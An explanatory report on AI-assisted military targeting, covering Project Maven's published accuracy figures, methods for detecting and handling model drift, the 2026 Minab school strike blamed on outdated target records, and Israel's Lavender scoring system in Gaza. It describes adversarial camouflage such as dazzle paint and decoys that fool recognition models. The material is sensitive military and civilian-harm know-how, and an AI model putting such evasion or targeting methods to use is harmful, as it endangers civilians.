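Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer working at the Pentagon, wanted software to make the first pass through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, that a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. In the demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

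Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, Project Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. However, Kraus reports that during the early deployment in Somalia, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them at times, once by detecting a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

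The two accounts may describe different places or versions of the software. Both could also be true of the same software if the first figure is recall and the second concerns precision. For example, if software finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also draws 100 boxes around bushes and clouds, 56% of its boxes are wrong.

Good training data was hard to get. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old footage but couldn't use it. Volunteers from the military services labelled images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms labelled images with varying success. Bad labels can make a model less accurate and its test scores unreliable, because the model learns from them and testers then score it against them.

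Google, an early supplier, left the project after its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir became the main partner and built the Maven Smart System, where most users now see Maven's results. The think-tank explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS in Washington, distinguishes this platform from the recognition models that feed it. A single accuracy figure for "Maven" can mislead because the platform displays detections from many models and sensors, each with its own error rate.

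A yellow box on the screen marks a possible target in satellite or drone imagery. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that troops must not strike. A user reviews the label in the yellow box. If it is right, the user can compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order an attack from the same interface. CSIS describes this validation as quick and straightforward, and one officer quoted by Kraus used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession.

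### The published accuracy figures

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures comparing Maven with soldiers. In York's (2024) account, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Air Force Times instead gives the lowest figure as below 30%, for bad weather or poor visibility in general, and refers to "objects" rather than tanks. None of these accounts gives the number of images, the sensors or the rate of false alarms.

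The comparison with soldiers also leaves out how much ground soldiers and software can each cover. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over an area and analysts have time to look at a tenth of the imagery. At 84% accuracy, they would find about eight. Software that scans all of it would find 60, or 30 in snow. Manson reports that Maven's developers made much the same argument, and that they struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans because nobody had established a human baseline.

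False alarms weaken that argument. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, puts them at ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a 20-by-20-kilometre area would produce 4,000 incorrect detections, and an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need about 11 hours to clear them.

The snow figure is more worrying for anyone using the map. When recall falls from 60% to 30%, the screen shows half as many tanks, and users cannot tell from it whether the system is missing more tanks or half of them have left.

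The 2024 figures are old, and the software has surely changed since then, but there seems to be no newer public figure for Maven's overall accuracy. Air Force Times was still quoting the old ones in 2026. Officials have mostly published measures of speed and use. Whitworth reported that the models' time lag had improved by 80% in a year and that Maven had 20,000 active users. He said the best way to measure a year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process images. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no recognition rate. The Pentagon began a large collection effort on Chinese ships in 2023. Manson reports that the software can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that its accuracy is still lower than anyone would want.

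More people are using Maven in more places. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record, with its own line of funding, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Each new climate or enemy may expose the software to conditions unlike those in its training data.

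### How a model that worked stops working

The simplest kind of drift is a change in the inputs. A model trained mainly on deserts may have learned to look for a dark shape on pale, dry ground, and so may not recognize a tank in snow. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's models had success rates of 70% in Afghanistan, which dropped to 30% against green jungle in the Philippines. Even a drop of ocean spray on the lens can interfere with tracking on drone boats that have only one camera, Manson writes.

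A change in vehicle variant alone can reduce accuracy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes an experiment with radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Researchers usually train and test on exactly the same vehicles in the same configurations, but in this experiment they trained on one variant of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, and one of the T-72 tank, then tested on other variants of both. Averaged over 100 training runs, accuracy fell from more than 90% to about 72%. A unit might not think of these variants as new, because they belong to the same models of vehicle.

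A different problem arises when each type of object looks the same but the mix changes. Most tanks in view may be intact early in a war, but many may be wrecks a year later. This lower base rate of intact tanks reduces the software's precision.

This kind of drift is unusual in that operators can correct for it without new labels. The share of vehicles that the software flags is *s* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), where *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the true share of intact tanks. Rearranged, this gives

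*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose a classifier with 80% recall (*r*) and a 5% false-alarm rate (*f*) now flags 12.5% of vehicles. Then *b* is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%, so only 64% of its flags are right and the unit knows to trust each one less. This correction assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate have stayed the same. They had changed in Ukraine, because Maven's algorithms could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, and so could not be used to assess battle damage.

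What a sign indicates can also change, usually because the enemy has noticed it. Suppose camouflage netting beside fresh vehicle tracks has nearly always indicated an artillery piece. If the enemy starts putting nets over logs and driving a truck past them, the software will still recognise the netting and tracks, but they will no longer reliably indicate artillery.

Finally, the supplier may change the model. After Google left, another company maintained its Maven algorithms until Apple bought that company in 2020 and stopped the work. A larger replacement became likely in 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its model, Claude. The label obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and the Maven Smart System had relied on it for language-model functions. Anthropic challenged the label in court,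 and CSIS found it unclear which company's model would replace Claude. Palantir's software can connect to many models, as the company maintains, but a prompt that one model handles well may produce omissions or inventions in another.

Users would hear about a change on that scale, but they may not notice a smaller update if the system's name and screen stay the same. The supplier might retrain the model, compress it to run faster or alter the confidence score at which a detection box appears. Any of these updates can suddenly reduce accuracy, even if the weather, the enemy and the sensors are the same as they were during testing.

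An outdated target record is a separate failure from a loss of accuracy in recognition software, because the software can work correctly while the database contains an old entry. An outdated record seems to have been the problem in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### The pace of retraining in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 exposed Maven to several of these changes at once. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks and could not pick out objects in the snow. Manson reports that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected more satellite data and sent the algorithm vendors images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv. After retraining, the scores began to recover.

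Kraus writes that by May, about ten weeks after the invasion, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had resolved some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. This suggests roughly how long the first repairs took. If Bloomberg's snow figure describes the software as it stood in 2024, those repairs were incomplete, because Maven was still missing most tanks in snow two winters later.

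The normal development cycle was of a similar length. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with the Corps and its contractors, describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to match military exercises. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it for different weather conditions. This is a good example of cooperation, but it also means that detecting drift depended on soldiers sensing that something was wrong.

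The opponent can adapt in less than 90 days. By June 2026 Russian forces were painting vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys, who explains that striped vehicles no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians can change the paint. The retrained software may by then treat stripes as a sign of a Russian military truck, so that removing them, or painting them on a decoy, would cause a new kind of error.

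Ukrainian developers have organised their work around this cycle. They favour small models that run on cheap chips and are quick to update and retrain, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The training images come from the developers' own battlefield operations, social media and the defence ministry's data, which Ukraine has since opened to eligible allies. The United States has also moved towards faster retraining. Whitworth described a tool called GAMBLER that lets troops train a specialised recognition model in the field in hours or days instead of months.

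No one appears to have published how often Ukrainian units retrain their models, but a hypothetical example shows how delays reduce accuracy. If the enemy changes its camouflage every 30 days and a new model takes ten days, the software is out of date a third of the time. If recall is 60% when the model is current and 30% when it is not, the average is 50%. On a 90-day retraining cycle, the enemy could go through two paint schemes before the developers released an update. Even constant retraining has not overcome ordinary concealment. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are still camouflaged.

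### Rerunning a fixed test

The simplest way to look for drift is to run the software on a fixed set of images with known contents, at regular intervals and after any update. Because the images never change, any change in the score must come from the system, so this is the best way to detect updates that a supplier has not announced.

Repeating a test on the same images works best when testers compare results image by image. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right in March and 780 in April, with 30 images going from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, though a two-point change in the total might look like noise. For a language model, testers first need to know how much the score varies between runs when nothing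 has changed.

The weakness of a fixed test is that it covers only past conditions, so an unchanged model would get the same score every week even if snow fell and the enemy repainted its trucks. Testers can partly make up for this by preparing separate sets for desert, forest and snow, or by making the images harder in measured steps. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), for instance, tracks accuracy as rain, snow and other cover hide more and more of a vehicle. A unit can use such results to estimate in advance roughly how much snow the model can handle. However, testers cannot prepare a set for a paint scheme that the enemy has not yet invented.

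### Scoring against what turns out to be true

To measure the software's current accuracy, testers have to score it on current images, which they can't do until they have confirmation of what the images show. A second sensor may pass over the site the next day, or troops may reach it a month later. If confirmation takes six weeks, the score reflects the model's accuracy six weeks ago, and in Ukraine the camouflage pattern could have changed since then.

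Testers also need enough confirmed cases to detect a drop in recall. If they confirm 100 tanks and the software had found 60, the true recall could plausibly lie between about 50% and 70%. A drop from 60% to 30% would be obvious within a few dozen cases, but a drop to 55% would take well over a thousand to establish, and the season might change before the unit had collected them.

Which cases get confirmed matters as much as how many. Investigators seldom visit sites that the software passed over, so measuring recall means picking areas at random, including some where the software detected nothing, and searching them thoroughly. Counting every accepted detection as correct would produce plenty of data at once, but if analysts were accepting boxes in rapid succession, the score would measure their willingness to agree and might well stay high while accuracy fell.

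### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Statistical tests on the inputs need no labels, so analysts can run them without waiting for labelled data. A two-sample test compares a reference sample of images with a recent one and estimates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both came from the same source.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new images on one measurement at a time, such as average brightness. For every brightness level, testers work out what share of each sample is darker than that level, then take the largest gap between the two shares. With 200 images in each sample, a gap above about 14 percentage points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Fresh snow might easily produce a gap of 35 points. To compare whole pictures, testers can instead train a small classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it does no better than chance,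 it has found no difference.

Statistical tests for drift become too sensitive when samples are large. With 20,000 images in each sample, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points is statistically significant, although it would rarely matter to an operator. A unit that tests 50 measurements every week at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a week even if nothing changes.

The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, measures the size of a change instead. Testers divide the inputs into categories and calculate

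PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) · ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is a category's share in the reference data, *q* is its share in recent data and ln is the natural logarithm. By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as a small change and a value above 0.25 as a major one that calls for action.

Suppose the reference images were 50% open ground, 30% forest and 20% snow, and by December the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Open ground contributes (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.102. Forest contributes nothing because its share hasn't changed. Snow contributes (0.2 − 0.4) × ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.139. The index is the sum of these, 0.24, which is just under the alarm level.

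Whether that is good depends on the model's accuracy in each kind of terrain, which the index does not measure. In a hypothetical case, the software finds 70% of tanks on open ground, 60% in forest and 30% in snow, and each terrain's share of the tanks matches its share of the imagery.

| Open ground / forest / snow | Stability index | Alarm at 0.25? | Share of tanks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (reference) | 0 | No | 59% |
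| 30 / 30 / 40 | 0.24 | No | 51% |
| 25 / 55 / 20 | 0.32 | Yes | 56.5% |

The move into snow lowers recall by eight percentage points without triggering the alarm, while the move into forest triggers it with a drop of only two and a half. If snow's share rose by one more point, to 41%, and open ground's fell by the same amount, the index would jump to 0.27 and trigger the alarm, although recall would be only 0.4 points lower. Banks adopted this threshold for loan applicants, and there is no particular reason it should suit tank detection. A military user would do better to set a threshold by working out which shifts the model handles badly.

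The index also depends on the categories and the sample. With ten categories and only 50 images in each sample, random variation alone would produce an average value of roughly 0.36, well above the alarm level. If a category is missing from the reference data, the formula divides by zero. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small number, so the result for a new category depends on the number they chose.

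Accuracy can also collapse with no visible shift. A terrain index would stay at zero if the enemy swapped one variant of the T-72 for another on the same ground, and the radar experiment suggests how much accuracy could be lost. An index with categories such as "truck on road" would also miss a change to striped trucks. The decoys under netting are even harder to detect, because if they look exactly like the real thing, only ground truth could reveal them, not a test on images.

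### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

The last method uses the confidence score that a classifier attaches to each prediction. If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy, so a fall in one indicates a fall in the other. A common refinement uses a threshold. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the labelled reference images. Testers find the confidence level that exactly 80% of those images exceed, say 0.65. If only 55% of next month's images exceed 0.65, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 55%, and they can do this the same day because the new images don't need to be labelled.

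The accuracy estimate can be quite good for mild changes that resemble something in the training data. But it relies on calibration, which is one of the first things to degrade when conditions change. The Air Force missile program was right about 25% of the time on a new sensor angle while reporting 90% confidence. The estimate would have been about 90%, or 65 points too high, in the situation where it was needed most.

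The method is also poor at counting missed objects, because an unrecognised tank often produces no box and so no confidence score to average. A model that finds only the easiest 30% of tanks in the snow could be highly confident about every tank it finds. A falling estimate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady one is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

None of these methods covers every kind of drift, and some take much more effort than others. A sensible arrangement would run the least demanding ones all the time, rerun the fixed test after every update, and use any alarm to decide where to focus the limited effort available for establishing ground truth. A small random sample should be checked even when there is no alarm, because decoys may not trigger one.

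### Retraining, narrowing and withdrawal

Once a unit knows that accuracy has fallen, the usual response is to retrain the model, which requires many images of the new conditions. *Point, click, destroy* puts the requirement at perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images for a single algorithm. Where real images are scarce, developers can generate them. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses an image generator to produce images of military vehicles in desert, mud, forest and snow, ranging in quality from crisp photographs to blurred surveillance footage. Synthetic images help with conditions that developers thought to include, but they can't supply the details of a vehicle that nobody has photographed.

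A retrained model may also get worse at what it used to do well. If developers train heavily on snow, recall in the desert can fall, so they need to rerun all the old reference sets before release. Testing and approval both take time. By May 2025 the NGA had accredited two models under a pilot scheme launched in August 2024. Whitworth promised to make the process swift, but it is hard to accredit a model carefully if it is replaced every few days. The NGA could instead approve the retraining procedure and a fixed set of tests, so that each new version needs only to pass those tests.

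Until a new model is ready, commanders can narrow the conditions in which troops may use the old one. They might allow it on open ground but not in snow, or for finding vehicles but not for judging whether a strike has destroyed them. The Americans did something similar on a large scale in Ukraine, where they cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen. The system can enforce such limits by checking for snow cover or an unfamiliar sensor angle before it draws any boxes. Where it does not run the model, the map has to show the area as unassessed, because a blank area looks like one without tanks.

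The remaining option is to disconnect the software, as the special operators in Somalia did. That was easy in 2017 because they had never depended on it, but disconnecting it has since become much harder. Probasco found that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Turning off one recognition model would leave the maps and the rest of the platform running, but 20 people could not search by hand all the imagery the model had been scanning. A unit that wants to keep this option has to decide beforehand which areas its analysts would cover first, and practise covering them.

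Cukor held that the military had to field AI before it was ready. The argument, as Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, was that only fielding it would improve it and build soldiers' trust and know-how. The war in Ukraine partly supports this view, since the images used to repair Maven could hardly have come from anywhere else. But collecting images in a war doesn't require anyone to act on the model's detections. A unit can run a new or doubtful model in the background while analysts work as before, then compare the results. This would produce training data, an accuracy figure for the actual conditions, and the human baseline that Maven's developers lacked. It also takes analysts' time, which the software was meant to save, so a commander under pressure may be reluctant to do it for long.

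## The Minab school strike and out-of-date target data

Outdated records, rather than poor image recognition, seem to have led to the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. American target records still classed the building as military about ten years after a fence separated it from the naval base next door.

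### The strike

A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces hit the school by mistake while attacking the base (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). President Trump at first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in this war uses, and video evidence also points to the United States.

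Accounts of the sequence differ. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. In the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a father who was waiting at the door says two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. If he is right, nobody could have reassessed the target between missiles.

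*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the Minab school strike the deadliest reported strike of the war, but the death toll varies by source. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that it killed 150 students, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian officials told Reuters that more than 175 children and teachers died. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Some of the variation arises because some counts cover only students and others cover everyone killed, but the figures of 150 students and 120 children can't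 both be right.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up, the watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. In December 2025, dozens of people were apparently playing in the courtyard, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

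The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command was probably responsible for the school's entry. The DIA passed the building to Central Command with a code that marked it as military, and officers there turned the entry into coordinates. Sources disagree about how the entry described the building. In one account, it was listed as a naval facility. One of the Post's sources said it had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

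At least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but did so in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

The Decoder also cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery used was seven years old. That is far too old for a strike, but its age cannot fully explain the mistake, because pictures from about 2019 should already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area. Either nobody examined that part of the image closely, or somebody did and left the old label in place.

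Several later steps could have exposed the error. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Just Security points out that US targeting doctrine also requires officers to confirm a target's current status instead of accepting an existing label. But target vetting, the formal check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting. Military lawyers also examine targets, though a lawyer working from the same label would have had no reason to object.

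The United States made the same mistake in 1999, when the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

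### What part AI played

The campaign used AI on a large scale. The Post's sources said that the Maven Smart System suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued their coordinates. O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. This does not establish that software selected the school. Officials told Barnes and colleagues that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools caused the error, and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list.

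Other accounts give AI a larger role. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though the article also calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor mentions reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but does not explain what the software did.

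These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have taken an old entry from the database and ranked it high enough for the first day's strikes. Just Security suggests that a tool like this may have given the outdated label "a false aura of analytical confidence". In that case the error came from the database, but the software made people less likely to question it.

Some observers think the pace AI made possible left too little time for checking. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that each target is legitimate, so mistakes will happen. The Post's sources said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command, and that older targets may not have received fresh vetting. This explanation fits the school less well than it fits targets found during the fighting, because the school was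 a fixed building and analysts had almost seven years after the 2019 note to correct its entry. Still, a command that strikes 1,000 targets in a day needs all 1,000 entries to be correct at once. A smaller opening attack might have left out a minor naval site or given reviewers more time to check it.

Others argue that more AI would have prevented the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials believe analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Human reviewers look over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they usually ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked in this case, and a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to be suspicious. If software automatically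 compared images of every target, the check would not depend on a reviewer noticing a problem first.

Albergotti goes too far in calling this an error that AI would be unlikely to make. Software could have found the school only if someone had connected it to the right sources and set it to look for civilian use. Maven was already in service and, as far as is publicly known, gave no warning. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up the errors in them. He also said that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm.

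### Why testing the model would not reveal the error

Suppose a building has become a school, but a database still lists it as a naval facility and software labels it that way on a map. Neither a claim-by-claim check nor repeated questions would reveal the error, just as they wouldn't with a chatbot that accurately repeats a false source. Tests for drift would also miss it, because neither the software nor the database entry has changed since the building became a school.

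Testing can even favour the worse system if testers take their ground truth from the same database. If 20 of 1,000 sites have out-of-date labels, software that copies the database would score 100%, although only 98% of its answers are true. Software that examines new images and classifies every site correctly would score 98%, because the testers would count its 20 corrections as errors. Testers can avoid this only by labelling the test sites from fresh evidence.

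### Checking the records

The simplest improvement is to store the date and origin of each fact in an entry. The entry needs separate dates for the latest image and the last assessment of the building's use, along with the assessor's unit and evidence. With a single "last updated" field, correcting a spelling mistake could make a ten-year-old judgement look new. Recording the origin also shows when several documents repeat the same source. If a map, a target folder and a legal summary all take their label from one DIA entry, their agreement is not independent evidence that the label is correct.

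An expiry rule would keep an old entry out of strike plans until someone has reassessed it. If a share *h* of military sites turns civilian each year, the chance that a site's military label is still right after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5%, about five in 1,000 labels would be wrong after one year and 49 after ten. An agency could estimate the real rate by re-examining a random sample of entries.

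Expiry would matter most for sites that analysts seldom look at. Iran's navy, for example, had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. But if reviewers can renew an entry with one click, entries will get new dates without fresh checks, so the system should require a new image and a written reason for the classification to renew an entry.

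Automatically comparing entries for the same place across databases, known as reconciliation, would address the failure reported from 2019. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. Livingstone puts the school less than 100 yards from the base, so a program that matched everything within that distance would also flag legitimate military buildings as schools. Matching entries by the outline of each building would work better. When two entries disagree, the system should block the target until a person resolves the conflict. If it kept the newest entry instead, a routine renewal of the old label could override the analyst's note.

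Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. The school had its own website and appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. If ten of 1,000 targets had become civilian, and the comparison caught nine of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the other 990, reviewers would have to examine 108 targets to find nine errors, and would still miss one. Such low precision would be unacceptable in a tool that finds targets, but here a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school online, so a match should prompt a closer look rather than automatically remove the target.

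Mandatory target vetting would add a human check to these automated ones. The reviewer should look at a recent image and say what the building appears to be before seeing its database label. At two hours per target, vetting 1,000 targets would take 50 analysts a 40-hour week, which seems manageable before a planned war. At the campaign's average of about 430 targets a day, vetting would take more than 100 analysts working eight hours every day. A command without enough analysts would have to strike fewer targets.

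Finding those analysts may be difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A former Pentagon official quoted by Hürriyet Daily News linked the strike to the Trump administration's staff reductions. Shanahan still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

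### The replacement database and the unpublished inquiry

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which is at the centre of the targeting system, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The DIA plans to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The Decoder reports that the change is years behind schedule, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson referred only in general terms to the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

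The agency has since announced other modernisation work. Bennet (2026) reports in *DIA CIO Calls for Adoption of Agile, Data-Centric Modernization Models* that in July 2026 its chief information officer called for a move away from modernising one application at a time. This matters for Minab because the 2019 note was in an application that did not share data with the target database. Edwards (2026) reports in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* that in August the agency's chief AI officer described a 90-day sprint to build an agency-wide AI platform. Such a platform might make it easier to search several databases together, but analysts would still have to correct the entries. MARS seems to have no public completion date.

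The military began a formal investigation of the strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June, senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the results, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). More than two dozen senators wrote in July to ask for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a recurrence, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on. In October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand repeated the demand after a report that officials meant to delay publishing the findings until after the midterm elections, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). The elections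 took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

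## Lavender in Gaza and the measurement of biased error

The strike on the school in Minab seems to have resulted from one wrong entry about a building. Software that scores a whole population can make the same kind of mistake thousands of times. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the software will keep misidentifying civilians who resemble the people an army is looking for. The best-known case is Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF disputes most of what journalists have reported about it.

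### What officers described and what the IDF denies

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, most of them thought to be junior members.

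The officers said that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after building a file of evidence on each one. Once it decided to target everyone in Hamas's military wing, it had far too many people to investigate by hand.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings instead of people, and much less is known about how it works than about how Lavender does. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, quotes the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting unit produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

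The IDF first said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). It then published a longer account, which it last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024). There, the IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people the army may attack. The IDF says that the Gospel does suggest buildings, but that an analyst has to examine the basis for each suggestion.

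The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants, and said "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. In the second case, both accounts could be true if Lavender is a database and a scoring tool with another name draws on it.

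How officers used the scores is less certain, because nearly all the evidence is anonymous testimony. The documentary *NAZA*, which opened in Venice in September 2026, draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is many more than the original six, but Abraham co-directed the film, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

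### How scoring by resemblance goes wrong

Even the type of machine learning Lavender uses is uncertain. The Lieber Institute at West Point describes it as supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. Human Rights Watch infers that it uses positive-unlabelled learning, and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak gives the same description in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). In this method, the army has a small set of people it believes are militants and a much larger set whose status it doesn't know.

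Software trained to tell these two sets apart estimates the chance that a person is already on the army's list of known militants. To turn this into the chance that the person is a militant, developers have to divide it by *c*, the share of all militants whom the army has listed. Suppose that 6% of people with a certain profile are on the list. If the army has listed one militant in ten, 60% of people with that profile are militants, but if it has listed one in five, only 30% are. The army cannot count the militants it doesn't know about, so *c* is a guess. A wrong guess doesn't change how the software ranks people, but a threshold set at 60% would no longer correspond to a 60% chance that a person is a militant.

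The calculation also assumes that the known militants are typical of the unknown ones. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the software may have had to look for junior members by their resemblance to more senior ones.

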